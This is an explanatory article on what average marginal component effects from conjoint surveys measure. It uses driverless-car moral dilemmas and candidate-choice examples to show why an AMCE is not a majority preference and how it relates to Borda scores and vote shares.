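# What average marginal component effects from conjoint moral surveys do and do not reveal

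## How a conjoint survey turns choices into an average effect

In a conjoint survey, people choose between options that differ in several features, which the researcher sets at random. Political scientists use the method to study how voters pick candidates and which immigrants citizens would admit. Other researchers have applied it to moral dilemmas, most famously in the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a driverless car should spare. Researchers usually report an average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the average change in the probability that people choose an option when one of its features changes. The AMCE does not measure how many people hold a preference, though readers often assume it does.

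### One dilemma, three attributes

Suppose the brakes of a driverless car fail, and it will hit either one young person crossing with the signal or three old people crossing against it. A respondent spares the young person. The reason may have been the person's youth, the lawful crossing, or both, and the answer doesn't show which. Asking ten thousand people the same question would not help, because youth and lawfulness would still appear together every time.

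*Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) points out that ordinary survey experiments can change several features at once, which makes their effects impossible to separate. One study it discusses changed an immigrant's face, name and country of origin together, so a difference in the answers could come from any of these, or from the education, language or religion that respondents inferred from them. A researcher can avoid this problem by changing a single word in a question, but then learns about only one feature at a time. People who have only one feature to think about may also answer differently from people who have several.

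In a conjoint survey, the researcher randomly draws each group's age, its size and whether it crosses lawfully, with a separate draw for each. Sometimes the young person is the one crossing against the signal, and sometimes three young people face one old one. Over many draws, the young and old groups come to have the same mix of sizes and of lawful and unlawful crossers, so if respondents still spare the young groups more often, age is the reason.

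An *attribute* is a feature that varies between options, here age, number or crossing. A *level* is one of an attribute's possible values, such as young or old. A *profile* is one complete option with a level for every attribute, such as "three old people crossing against the signal". Three attributes with two levels each give eight possible profiles. In a *forced choice*, the respondent must pick exactly one of the profiles shown. Because the draws for the two groups are independent, a respondent may well face two young groups, or even two identical ones.

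Published surveys are much larger than this. For their candidate experiment in July 2012, Hainmueller and his co-authors showed each of 311 Americans six pairs of imaginary presidential candidates, described by eight attributes including religion and income. The attributes allowed 186,624 profiles, but respondents judged only 3,466. No survey of that size can compare one complete profile with another, because hardly any profile appears more than a few times. Researchers therefore look at one attribute and average over the rest.

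*Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2019) traces the name "conjoint" to the mathematical psychology of the 1960s, when R. Duncan Luce, John Tukey and Amos Tversky worked out axioms for breaking complex judgments down into basic factors. Paul Green and Vithala Rao brought the idea to marketing research in 1971. It caught on there partly because customers could judge cars and hotels on paper before anyone built a prototype. Green (1986), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, counted hundreds of applications by industry researchers and consultants. Sociologists developed a closely related method, the factorial survey. The 2014 paper added a precise definition of the effect of a single attribute, and a proof that a randomised survey can estimate that effect without any theory of how respondents decide.

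### The AMCE, defined and calculated

The AMCE of young relative to old is an average of differences between two probabilities. The first is the probability that a respondent spares a young group with a given size and manner of crossing over a given opposing group. The second is the same probability when the group is old and everything else is unchanged. The second is subtracted from the first for every combination of size, crossing and opposing group, and the differences are averaged, with each combination weighted by how often the survey produces it.

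In symbols, let $Y_i(\ell, a, b)$ equal 1 if respondent $i$ would choose a profile that has level $\ell$ on the attribute under study and levels $a$ on its other attributes, when the opposing profile is $b$. Let it equal 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{AMCE} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y_i(\text{young}, a, b) - Y_i(\text{old}, a, b)\,\big],$$

where the expectation runs over $i$, $a$ and $b$. Nobody can observe both terms for the same respondent in the same choice, since the group on the screen is either young or old. Random assignment gets round the difficulty. When the researcher draws each attribute independently, as Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, restate the result, the AMCE equals a difference between two observable averages:

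$$\text{AMCE} = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid \text{young}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid \text{old}\,].$$

Researchers estimate the average effect by finding the proportion of profiles with each of two attribute levels that respondents chose, then subtracting one proportion from the other. Here is an invented survey of eight choices, each made by a different respondent.

| Choice | Group A | Group B | Spared |
|---|---|---|---|
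| 1 | one young, with the signal | one old, with the signal | A |
| 2 | one young, with the signal | three old, against the signal | B |
| 3 | three young, against the signal | three young, with the signal | A |
| 4 | one old, against the signal | three old, with the signal | B |
| 5 | one old, with the signal | one young, against the signal | B |
| 6 | three young, against the signal | one old, against the signal | A |
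| 7 | three old, against the signal | three old, with the signal | B |
| 8 | three young, with the signal | one young, against the signal | A |

Eight of the sixteen groups are young, and respondents spared five of them, or 0.625. They spared three of the eight old groups, or 0.375. The estimated AMCE of young relative to old is 0.625 − 0.375 = 0.25, or 25 percentage points. The AMCEs of the other attributes are calculated from the same eight rows. Respondents spared six of the eight groups of three and two of the eight lone pedestrians, so the AMCE of number is 0.50. They spared four of the eight groups crossing with the signal and four of the eight crossing against it, so the AMCE of lawful crossing is zero.

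The young and old groups in this table have exactly the same mix of sizes and crossings by design. In a real survey, random assignment balances the groups only approximately, and only over a great many choices. An effect of 0.25 would also be unusually large. Molitor and colleagues, drawing on a review of published conjoint studies, put the middle half of reported AMCEs at about 0.02 to 0.12. In the candidate experiment, being a Mormon rather than having no religion lowered a candidate's chance of being picked by 0.14, with a standard error of 0.03.

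### Three averages inside one number

The expectation in the formula covers three different kinds of variation, and each can hide something.

The AMCE is the mean of respondents' *individual effects*, where an individual effect is the same change calculated for one person alone. These effects can be positive for some people and negative for others. Bansak and colleagues asked 503 Americans to choose between imaginary Democratic candidates for the 2020 presidential election. Compared with supporting no path to citizenship, supporting one for all unauthorised immigrants without a criminal record raised a candidate's chances by 18 percentage points among Democrats and lowered them by 11 among Republicans. The AMCE for the whole sample combines these opposing effects into one figure.

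The average marginal component effect (AMCE) averages over the profile's other attributes. In a second experiment in the 2014 paper, Americans chose which of two immigrants to admit. Among immigrants with no plans to look for work, doctors had an advantage of 0.22 over janitors. Among those who already had a contract with an employer, the advantage was 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero. The AMCE of being a doctor combines these situations in the proportions the survey generated. Those proportions are the *profile distribution*, and changing them can change the AMCE even if no respondent changes their mind.

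The AMCE also averages over the opposing profile. A respondent might always choose the younger group and pick at random when the ages match. For this respondent, being young rather than old raises a group's chance of being chosen from 0.50 to 1 against an old group, and from 0 to 0.50 against a young one. The increase is 0.50 either way. So if the survey draws young and old independently and with equal chances, this respondent's AMCE for being young is 0.50, the maximum for any two-level attribute in such a survey.

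### What randomisation guarantees

Random assignment makes the profiles people see independent of the choices they are disposed to make, so differences in how often they choose young and old groups reflect the effect of age, plus chance. The estimate also depends on how respondents behave. They must choose the same profile from a given pair regardless of which pairs came before it and which profile is on the left. Hainmueller and colleagues checked whether earlier pairs mattered in the immigrant experiment by estimating effects separately for each of the five choices respondents made. Needing an interpreter rather than speaking fluent English lowered the probability of being chosen by 0.13 to 0.19, compared with 0.16 when the choices were pooled, and the five estimates did not differ significantly.

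Simple subtraction also requires the attributes to be independent of one another. The immigrant experiment ruled out doctors without a college education, so the researchers had to compare education levels within each profession and then take a weighted average. The AMCE of having little schooling was then defined only for the professions that the survey allowed for immigrants with little schooling. Each respondent also makes several choices, which tend to resemble each other, so researchers who treat them as independent will understate their uncertainty. Researchers usually correct for this by grouping, or "clustering", the answers by respondent when they calculate standard errors.

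Estimating an AMCE does not require a model of how people decide. Marketing researchers and economists have usually started with such a model and fitted it to the data, which is efficient if the model is right. Hainmueller and colleagues do without one, and their estimate of the AMCE is unbiased whether respondents add up weighted attributes, follow a strict order of priorities, or settle for the first acceptable option. In practice, most researchers run a linear regression of choices on attribute levels. Molitor and colleagues show that this does not require preferences to be additive, because when attributes are randomised independently, the regression coefficient equals the AMCE even if attributes interact. But since the AMCE is compatible with every way of deciding, researchers cannot tell from the AMCE alone which one people used.

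### Marginal means

The two proportions from the table, 0.625 and 0.375, are *marginal means*. A marginal mean is the proportion of profiles with a given level that respondents chose. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) describes it as the favourability of profiles with that level, ignoring all their other features. In a forced choice between two profiles, respondents choose exactly one, so the neutral value is 0.5. An AMCE compares two levels, and when attributes are drawn independently, it equals one level's marginal mean minus the other's.

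The distinction matters when researchers compare groups of respondents. Suppose age has three equally likely levels, child, adult and old, with marginal means of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.35 among parents, and 0.60, 0.40 and 0.50 among everyone else. Both groups spare children equally often. If "old" is the reference level, the AMCE of being a child is 0.25 for parents and 0.10 for the rest, so parents appear to favour children more. If "adult" is the reference level, the AMCEs are 0.05 and 0.20, and parents appear to favour children less. Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley (2019), in *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments*, found this problem in published work and concluded that comparisons of AMCEs between groups can have an arbitrary sign, size and statistical significance. They recommend reporting marginal means to describe what different groups favour.

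### An effect on choices is not a count of people

The marginal mean of 0.625 means that respondents spared 62.5% of the profiles with young people. Those profiles differed in size and crossing and were paired with many different opposing profiles, so the figure is not the percentage of people who would spare the young.

Every choice in the invented table fits the rule of sparing the larger group, or the younger group if the sizes are equal. Suppose everyone in a large population follows this rule and tosses a coin when size and age both match. Age then matters only when the sizes match, which happens in half of all pairs. In those pairs, being young rather than old raises a group's probability of being spared by 0.50, so the AMCE of young relative to old is 0.25. Now suppose instead that half the population puts age first and the other half ignores it. The individual effects are 0.50 and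 zero, so the AMCE is again 0.25. If a young and an old group were otherwise identical, everyone in the first population would choose to spare the young, but only half of the second would have that preference, and the rest would be indifferent.

A researcher who has only an AMCE of 0.25 cannot tell these populations apart. The AMCE measures the average effect of age on choices in the situations the survey generates, not how many people prefer to spare the young. Bansak and colleagues caution that a positive AMCE does not imply that a majority has this preference.

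## Why a positive effect need not be a majority preference

The sign of an attribute's AMCE can be the opposite of the majority's preference. The AMCE averages how much the attribute sways each person's choices, so a few people swayed strongly one way can outweigh many swayed slightly the other way, and a larger sample doesn't fix this. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, showed that it can happen even when every respondent has a consistent ranking of the options and always chooses according to it.

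### Five voters and four candidates

Their example has four candidates who differ only in gender and party: a male Republican (MR), a female Republican (FR), a male Democrat (MD) and a female Democrat (FD). The table below shows how five voters rank them. In any contest between two candidates, each voter picks the one they rank higher. The points in the left column are the number of rivals the voter ranks below that candidate.

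| Points | Voters 1, 2 and 3 | Voters 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | MR | FD |
| 2 | FR | FR |
| 1 | MD | MD |
| 0 | FD | MR |

Voters 1, 2 and 3 prefer the male candidate to the female candidate when both are Republicans and when both are Democrats. Voters 4 and 5 prefer the woman in both cases. So three of the five voters prefer the man whenever the candidates belong to the same party.

Voters 1 to 3 care more about party, while voters 4 and 5 care more about gender, as Imai (2020) points out in *Conjoint Controversy*, a set of slides discussing the paper. Voters 1 to 3 choose any Republican over any Democrat, and consider gender only when both candidates are from the same party. Voters 4 and 5 choose any woman over any man, and consider party only when both candidates are the same gender.

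There are six possible contests:

| Contest | Votes |
|---|---|
| MR against FR | 3 to 2 |
| MR against FD | 3 to 2 |
| MR against MD | 3 to 2 |
| MD against FR | 0 to 5 |
| MD against FD | 3 to 2 |
| FR against FD | 3 to 2 |

Men win three of the four contests against women, each by 3 votes to 2. In the fourth, the male Democrat gets no votes against the female Republican, because voters 1 to 3 want the Republican and voters 4 and 5 want the woman. Over the four contests, men receive 9 votes and women 11.

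To calculate the AMCE, Abramson and his co-authors compare how men and women of the same party do against every opponent. The male Republican collects 9 votes over his three contests and the female Republican collects 10. The male Democrat collects 5 and the female Democrat 6. That makes 14 votes for men and 16 for women, out of a possible 30 each (two candidates, three contests, five voters). The AMCE of being male is therefore

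$$\frac{14}{30} - \frac{16}{30} = -\frac{1}{15}.$$

Women have the advantage on average, although most voters prefer men. Calculating the effect separately for each party doesn't reveal this majority preference either, because being male loses a candidate one vote in fifteen, whether the candidate is a Republican or a Democrat.

Suppose the survey had included only Republican candidates. The only contest would be MR against FR, which the man wins by 3 to 2, so the AMCE of being male would be 3/5 − 2/5 = +1/5. It would also be +1/5 with only Democratic candidates. The sign changes when the survey also pairs candidates from different parties, even though the voters' preferences stay the same.

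### The AMCE as a Borda count

Each candidate's vote total equals their total points in the first table. The male Republican, for example, gets 3 points from each of three voters and none from the other two, for a total of 9. These points are *Borda scores*. An option's Borda score is the number of alternatives it beats in a person's ranking. The Borda count is a voting method in which the option with the highest total score wins.

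Abramson and colleagues proved that this holds in general. If the survey draws every profile with equal probability, the AMCE is proportional to the difference between the average Borda scores of the two levels. The reason is simple. Suppose there are $Q$ possible profiles, and one of them has a Borda score of $b$ in somebody's ranking. Against an opponent drawn at random, it wins $b$ times out of $Q$. One time in $Q$ it meets an identical profile, and the person tosses a coin. Its chance of being chosen is thus $(b + \tfrac{1}{2})/Q$. Subtracting one level's average chance from the other's removes the halves, and leaves

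$$\text{individual effect} = \frac{\text{average Borda score with the level} - \text{average Borda score without it}}{Q}.$$

The AMCE is the mean of these individual effects. The five-voter calculation excluded contests between identical candidates, so it divided by $Q - 1 = 3$ instead of $Q = 4$. If such contests are allowed, as they are when a survey draws the two profiles independently, the AMCE is −1/20 instead of −1/15. The sign is the same, and the rest of this section divides by $Q$.

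The formula shows how two voters outweighed three. Voters 1 to 3 each rank the man in each party one position above the woman, which adds up to three positions in the man's favor. Voters 4 and 5 each rank the woman two positions above the man, which adds up to four in the woman's favor.

A majority vote on gender would ignore these distances and consider only which candidate each voter ranks higher. The distances also depend on candidates outside the comparison. Voter 4 puts the female Republican two places above the male Republican only because the male Democrat comes between them. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proposed that a good voting rule should disregard such third options, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which the Borda count violates.

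People have long argued over whether that is a fault. Maskin (2022) objects that Arrow's condition makes a voting rule insensitive to how intense people's preferences are, and proves that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies a weaker version of the condition together with several other standard ones. Nitzan and Nitzan's *Balancing Democracy* measures how far majority rule neglects intensity and how far the Borda rule neglects majorities, and concludes that majority rule does better. Either way, the two rules can pick different winners. In the example, the male Republican beats every other candidate by 3 to 2, but the female Republican has the highest Borda total.

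"Intensity" here means how far an attribute moves a person's choices when other attributes also differ, which need not match how strongly the person feels. Voters 4 and 5 might find the whole election boring, but if gender matters even slightly more to them than party, they will always choose the woman. The AMCE will then give their preference twice as much weight as the preference of a voter who puts party first.

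### One person's priorities: 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8

With more attributes, the differences in weight can be much larger. Suppose a person judges profiles by three yes/no attributes, A, B and C, and prefers "yes" on each. The person follows a *lexicographic rule*, a strict order of priorities. A decides the choice whenever the profiles differ on it. B counts only when the profiles tie on A, and C only when they tie on both A and B.

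There are eight profiles. The person ranks "yes, yes, yes" at the top with a Borda score of 7, then "yes, yes, no" with 6, and so on down to "no, no, no" with 0. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ equal 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the score of any profile is

$$4a + 2b + c.$$

Switching A from "no" to "yes" raises a profile by four places, switching B by two, and switching C by one. Dividing by eight gives individual effects of 1/2 for A, 1/4 for B and 1/8 for C.

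Counting ties gives the same numbers. A can decide every choice, and its effect is 1/2. B matters only when the two profiles match on A, which happens in half of all pairs, so its effect is half as large. C matters only when the profiles match on both A and B, which happens in a quarter of pairs. Each step down the list halves the effect again, so the attribute in position $k$ has an effect of $1/2^k$.

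These effects are also the extremes. Ganter (2021), in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, proves that if a survey draws the levels of an attribute with equal probability, the AMCE is at most $1 - 1/L$ in absolute value, where $L$ is the number of levels. For a yes/no attribute the limit is 1/2, which is the effect of A. The minimum applies to a person who always prefers "yes" to "no" when everything else is equal. That person must rank each "yes" profile at least one place above the otherwise identical "no" profile, and with eight profiles this gives an effect of at least 1/8, which is the effect of C.

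Two people can prefer "yes" on the same attribute with equal consistency, yet one can contribute four times as much to the AMCE as the other.

### An intense minority

In the driverless car example, the groups can differ in age, size and manner of crossing. In an invented population, 30% of people put age first and always spare the younger group. The other 70% spare the larger group. If the groups are the same size, these people spare the one crossing with the signal, and if both groups are crossing the same way, they spare the older group.

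Asked about a young person and an old person in otherwise identical situations, 70% of this population would spare the old one. But age is the last tie-breaker for the 70%, so being young has an individual effect of −1/8 for each of them. For the 30% it has an effect of +1/2. The AMCE of young relative to old is

$$0.30 \times \tfrac{1}{2} - 0.70 \times \tfrac{1}{8} = 0.1500 - 0.0875 = +0.0625.$$

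A researcher would correctly report that youth raises a group's chance of being spared by about six percentage points, but a reader could easily mistake this for evidence that most people favour the young.

Sixteen of the dilemmas have a young group facing an old one, because each group can be either of two sizes and can cross in either of two ways.

| Dilemma | Number out of 16 | Share sparing the young |
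|---|---|---|
| The young group is larger | 4 | 100% |
| The old group is larger | 4 | 30% |
| Same size, only the young cross with the signal | 2 | 100% |
| Same size, only the old cross with the signal | 2 | 30% |
| Same size and same manner of crossing | 4 | 30% |

If this population voted on all sixteen dilemmas, the old would win ten. But the young would get every vote in the six they won and 30% of the vote in the ten they lost, so their average share would be 56.25%. Like the men in the five-voter example, the old would win most contests but receive fewer votes overall.

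The intense minority could be smaller than 30%. If $p$ is the share of people who put youth first, the AMCE is positive whenever

$$\frac{p}{2} > \frac{1-p}{8},$$

which means whenever $p$ is above 20%. At exactly 20% the AMCE is zero, and the survey would seem to show that age doesn't matter, though four people in five would spare the old if all else were equal.

The threshold falls as the survey adds attributes that the majority cares about more than age. Suppose a researcher adds the pedestrians' fitness as one such attribute. Age now ranks fourth for the majority, and its effect on their choices shrinks to −1/16, while its effect on the minority's choices remains +1/2. Any minority larger than one in nine then makes the AMCE positive. With nine yes/no attributes and age ranked last by the majority, one person in the minority would balance 256 in the majority. Real populations are unlikely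 to be arranged this neatly, but the calculation shows that the sign of an AMCE does not by itself establish what most people prefer.

### What an AMCE implies about the share in favour

The same reasoning can be turned round, to ask what share of people might favour an attribute given its AMCE. Suppose that profiles are uniform and independent draws, that the attribute has two levels, and that each person's direction never changes: someone who prefers "yes" when everything else is equal does so whatever the other attributes are. Let $p$ be the share who prefer "yes". Each of them has an individual effect of at most 1/2. Each of the others has a negative effect of at least $1/Q$ in size. The AMCE therefore cannot exceed $p/2 - (1-p)/Q$, and rearranging gives

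$$p \;\geq\; \frac{\text{AMCE} + 1/Q}{1/2 + 1/Q}.$$

For the driverless car, $Q$ is 8 and the AMCE is 0.0625, so the lower bound is 0.1875/0.625, or 30%. The actual share in the invented population is also 30%, because support is as strong as possible and opposition is as weak as possible. The same is true of the five-voter example. The AMCE of being female is 1/20 when identical candidates can meet, and with $Q = 4$ the bound is 0.30/0.75, or 40%, which is two voters out of five.

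Swapping the roles gives an upper bound, where supporters are as mild as possible and opponents as intense as possible:

$$p \;\leq\; \frac{\text{AMCE} + 1/2}{1/2 + 1/Q}.$$

For the driverless car this is 90%. An AMCE of 0.0625 is therefore compatible with any share of people favouring the young from 30% to 90%. Here are the ranges for some other AMCEs.

| AMCE | Share in favour, three yes/no attributes | Share in favour, nine yes/no attributes |
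|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 23% to 83% | 4% to 100% |
| 0.0625 | 30% to 90% | 13% to 100% |
| 0.12 | 39% to 99% | 24% to 100% |
| 0.25 | 60% to 100% | just over 50% to 100% |

According to the review that Molitor and colleagues drew on, the middle half of published AMCEs fall between 0.02 and 0.12, which is too small to guarantee a majority preference. In a survey with many attributes, the lower bound on the share of respondents who prefer a feature is close to twice its AMCE, so only effects above about 0.25 would guarantee a majority, and such effects are rare. An attribute with more than two levels allows individual effects above 1/2, which lowers the bound further.

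Real data would weaken the bound in other ways too. Some respondents may be indifferent, like half the people in one of the populations described earlier. Allowing for them reduces the lower bound for the driverless car from 30% to 12.5%, though most of the remainder would then have no preference instead of an opposing one. Other respondents may reverse their preference between scenarios, for example by favouring the young among lawful crossers and the old among jaywalkers, so it isn't obvious which side to count them on. And because a survey only estimates the AMCE, a cautious researcher would put the lower end of its confidence interval into the formula.

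Abramson and colleagues also provide a method for bounding the proportion of respondents who prefer a given feature. The formulas here bound the same proportion in the simplest setting, with a yes/no attribute and equally likely profiles. They give the range of possible shares. A share near the middle of that range may well be more plausible than one at either end, but the AMCE contains no information about where in the range the true share lies.

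### When the sign does match the majority

Abramson and colleagues describe conditions under which the AMCE has the same sign as the majority preference. Some such conditions follow directly from the arithmetic. Let the people in favour of an attribute have an average individual effect of $s$, and let the people against it have an average effect of $-o$. If nobody is indifferent, then

$$\text{AMCE} = p\,s - (1-p)\,o.$$

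The sign of the AMCE matches the majority preference if everyone agrees on the direction. It also matches if supporters and opponents are equally intense on average, because $s$ and $o$ are then equal and the larger group determines the sign. Individuals may still differ widely in intensity, as long as the differences are unrelated to which side they are on.

The effect has the opposite sign from the majority preference only if the minority's preference is stronger than the majority's by a factor greater than the ratio of their sizes. A 60% majority outnumbers the minority by 3 to 2, so the minority's preference must be more than 1.5 times as strong. In the five-voter example, it was twice as strong. Against a 90% majority, it would have to be more than nine times as strong. Reversals therefore happen most easily when opinion is closely divided and when the minority cares about little else.

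According to Imai, the disagreement over the AMCE disappears if there are no interactions, either among the attributes or between the attributes and the respondents' characteristics. An interaction means that one thing's effect depends on another. Researchers often test for interactions among attributes, but the five-voter example has none on the scale of the AMCE, since being male lowers a candidate's chances by 1/15 in either party. The reversal comes entirely from differences between voters. If every voter responded to gender the same way, the average effect would equal each voter's own effect, so its sign would show the direction of every voter's preference.

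Abramson and colleagues show that the problem persists even when a researcher imposes a model of voting. In the five-voter example, suppose voters 1 to 3 give a candidate two points for being Republican and one for being male, while voters 4 and 5 give two points for being female and one for being a Democrat. Adding up the points reproduces every ranking in the example. The average weight on being male is (3 × 1 − 2 × 2)/5 = −1/5. Even a researcher who knew every voter's exact weights would get the wrong sign by averaging them. The researcher would have to count the voters with a positive weight to find that most voters prefer men.

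### Averages near zero in real surveys

An average close to zero is especially easy to misread because effects in opposite directions can cancel out. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) criticises the habit of concluding that an attribute does not matter because its AMCE has a narrow confidence interval around zero. Hainmueller and colleagues drew this conclusion about candidates' income in their 2014 paper. In the immigrant experiment from the same paper, the overall AMCEs suggested little difference between countries of origin, but Hainmueller and Hopkins showed in a separate article that respondents high and low in ethnocentrism favoured different countries.

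An average effect near zero can also hide broad agreement. In *Learning Preferences from Conjoint Data*, Acharya, Hainmueller and Xu (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 1,191 people each saw three pairs of imaginary candidates and chose one from each pair. The average effect of gender was statistically indistinguishable from zero, yet they estimate that 83% of respondents would prefer a woman to an otherwise identical man. For most of these people the preference was slight, enough to decide only between otherwise similar candidates. Gender accounted for less than 3% of the variation in how much they liked the candidates, compared with 66% for policy agenda. Being empathetic rather than assertive also had an average effect near zero, but in that case respondents were almost evenly divided, with an estimated 49% in favour and 51% against. Democrats tended to favour empathetic candidates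 and Republicans assertive ones.

The small average effect of gender also leaned towards women, so the two findings agree in direction. Together they show that two averages near zero can go with very different divisions of opinion. The 83% figure depends on a model, though. Acharya and colleagues assume that people add up weighted attributes, and they predict each person's weights from characteristics such as party, age and education. The figure is therefore the share of respondents whose characteristics predict a preference for women, and two people with the same characteristics may disagree.

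Researchers have started to distinguish AMCEs from majority preferences. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) reports both AMCEs and marginal means, and states that neither is a majority preference and that an AMCE can have the opposite sign from the majority preference. Older studies seldom made this distinction. Ganter reviewed 61 articles with forced-choice conjoint experiments in six political science journals. In 52, the researchers wanted to know what respondents prefer, and in the other nine they were also interested in election results. None asked only how an attribute affects who gets selected. All but two articles used the AMCE or a quantity derived from it. Defenders of the AMCE consider it the right choice for studying elections, because the intensity of preferences helps decide how many votes a candidate receives.

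## What the average does measure

The AMCE measures how much an attribute changes a candidate's expected vote share in an election with the same mix of voters and candidates as the survey. In *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes*, Bansak, Hainmueller and two colleagues (2023), three of whom introduced the AMCE in 2014, base their defence of it on this result. They accept that a positive AMCE need not mean that most voters prefer the attribute, but argue that people who study elections rarely need to know whether most voters do.

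### From answers to vote shares

In the five-voter example, three voters prefer men within either party. Suppose a party can field a man or a woman, doesn't yet know its opponent, and thinks each of the three possible rivals equally likely. Women win 16 of every 30 available votes and men win 14, so the party can expect about 7 percentage points more of the vote with a woman. This is the number the party needs, even though most of the voters prefer men.

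The general result is just as simple. A respondent's answer counts as 1 for the chosen profile and 0 for the other, and the average of these answers over all voters is a vote share. The AMCE is an average difference between answers, so it is also an average difference between vote shares:

$$\text{AMCE} = \mathbb{E}[\text{vote share} \mid \text{woman}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{vote share} \mid \text{man}].$$

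The equation requires the respondents to be a random sample of the voters, and the survey's profiles to follow the same probabilities as the election's candidates. It holds for any voter preferences. The rules for turning votes into seats don't matter either, since the equation is only about votes. It also covers elections with three or more candidates, as long as the survey shows respondents that many profiles at once.

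In both expectations the opponent is drawn at random and may be of either sex. Bansak and colleagues note that some researchers have confused the AMCE with a woman's chance of being chosen over a man. If the survey draws every attribute independently, contests between two women or two men average out at 50%, and the AMCE of a two-level attribute is the share won in direct contests minus one half. In the five-voter example, women win 55% of the votes cast in contests with men, so the AMCE is 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05 when identical candidates can meet.

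### Borda scores with unequal probabilities

Abramson and colleagues had shown that the AMCE compares Borda scores when every profile is equally likely. Bansak and colleagues extended the proof to surveys in which some profiles are more likely than others. They define a profile's *expected Borda score* as the number of times a person would choose it over $Q$ randomly drawn opponents, where $Q$ is the number of possible profiles:

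$$\text{expected Borda score of } x = Q \times \Pr(\text{the opponent ranks below } x).$$

If a voter ranks a Republican man first, then a Republican woman, a Democratic man and a Democratic woman, and all four are equally likely to appear, their scores are the ordinary 3, 2, 1 and 0. If four candidates in five are Republicans, with men and women equally common in each party, the scores become 2.4, 0.8, 0.4 and 0. The man's lead over the woman grows from 1 to 1.6 among Republicans and shrinks from 1 to 0.4 among Democrats. This happens because gender decides this voter's choice only when the parties match, and candidates of both parties now face Republicans more often.

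The AMCE is proportional to the difference between the two levels' expected Borda scores if the survey draws the two profiles in each pair independently. Attributes within a profile may be correlated, so Republican candidates can be older on average than Democratic ones, but one candidate's attributes must not affect the opponent's. Otherwise some profiles could face weaker opponents than others, and their scores would not be comparable.

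Most surveys satisfy this assumption. Some break it by discarding pairs of identical profiles, but such pairs are so rare in a large survey that the error is negligible. A mirrored design departs from it more seriously. If the researcher always sets a young group against an old one, respondents never compare two groups of the same age, so the proof doesn't apply.

### The right-handed candidate

Bansak and colleagues imagine that every voter would prefer a candidate with the same dominant hand if the candidates were otherwise identical. Since most people are right-handed, a count of preferences would show an enormous majority for right-handed candidates, perhaps larger than the majority on age, experience or any policy. Yet handedness would decide almost no votes, because real candidates differ in ways voters care about far more.

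An invented example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose 90% of voters prefer right-handed candidates and 10% prefer left-handed ones, but everyone considers handedness only after seven other yes/no attributes. For each voter, the effect of being right-handed is then plus or minus 1/256, and the AMCE is (0.90 − 0.10)/256, or about 0.3 percentage points. Suppose also that everyone puts abortion policy first, with 55% on one side and 45% on the other. The AMCE of that policy is (0.55 − 0.45)/2, or 5 points. A party that chose its candidates by counting preferences would focus on handedness, even though abortion policy has a much larger effect on its vote share.

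Bansak and colleagues compare the AMCE to a drug's average effect on health. A drug that saves a few lives can improve average health even if many more people suffer mild side effects, and few would object to that average. The comparison is only partly apt, because doctors can place a death and a headache on a common scale of harm, whereas the AMCE counts changed choices. An attribute changes many of a person's choices if the person ranks it high among the attributes listed, even if they have little at stake.

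### Vote share, victory and headcount

A candidate can gain votes without winning more elections or appealing to more people. The driverless car population from the previous section shows how these three can differ. There, 30% of people always spare the younger group, and the other 70% decide first by size, then by manner of crossing, and finally by age, favouring the old. Suppose they vote on which group to spare.

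| Quantity, for the young against the old | How to calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average vote share | Average the votes over all sixteen dilemmas | 56.25% |
| Chance of winning a majority | Count the dilemmas that the young win | 37.5% |
| Fraction who prefer the young | Count the people who usually spare the young | 30% |

Changing a group from old to young raises its expected vote share against a random opponent by 6.25 points but lowers its chance of winning by 12.5 points, if a tie counts as half a win.

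All three figures come from the same answers, and differ in when the researcher applies the 50% threshold. Let $Y$ equal 1 when a person spares the young group, let $\mathcal{V}$ stand for the people and let $\mathcal{A}$ stand for the dilemmas. Then

$$\text{chance of winning} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{A}}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{V}}[Y] > \tfrac12\}\big], \qquad \text{fraction in favour} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{V}}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{A}}[Y] > \tfrac12\}\big].$$

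To find the chance of winning, the researcher averages over people within each dilemma and counts the dilemmas in which the average is above one half. To find the fraction in favour, the researcher averages over each person's dilemmas and counts the people who spare the young in most of them, including dilemmas in which the groups also differ in other ways. The vote share has no threshold, so the order of averaging doesn't affect it. Imai points out that the fraction in favour need not equal the fraction who prefer the young when everything else is the same, although both are 30% in this population.

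Because the vote-share effect involves only averages, a researcher can estimate it by subtraction. Bansak and colleagues think that a researcher can also use ordinary conjoint data to estimate the effect on the chance of winning, with the help of a model. With eight yes/no attributes, there are about 16,000 possible contests between a woman and a man. A thousand respondents who each make 20 choices would give little more than one answer per contest, which is too few to tell who would win a majority. The researcher therefore has to use the model to predict the result of each contest from the candidates' attributes. Simulations by Bansak and colleagues suggest that this is feasible, and they expect more precise estimates from a survey that always pairs a woman with a man.

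Bansak and colleagues consider it essentially impossible to estimate the fraction of people who favour an attribute from a conjoint survey of the usual size, because each respondent gives only a handful of relevant answers. Suppose each person's choices match their own preference on age in 60% of dilemmas and go the other way in 40% because something else matters more. A researcher who classifies people by the majority of five answers will misclassify 32% of them. If 80% of the population favoured the young, the researcher would estimate 61%. Bansak and colleagues recommend other designs, such as asking people directly about the attribute. Acharya, Hainmueller and Xu have since estimated such fractions from conjoint data by modelling how much weight respondents give each attribute.

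### What election researchers study

Bansak and colleagues also reviewed 82 articles on voting published in four journals between 2015 and 2019. In 87% of them, a main outcome was vote shares or the individual vote choices that add up to them. The others studied outcomes such as the probability that a candidate or party wins.

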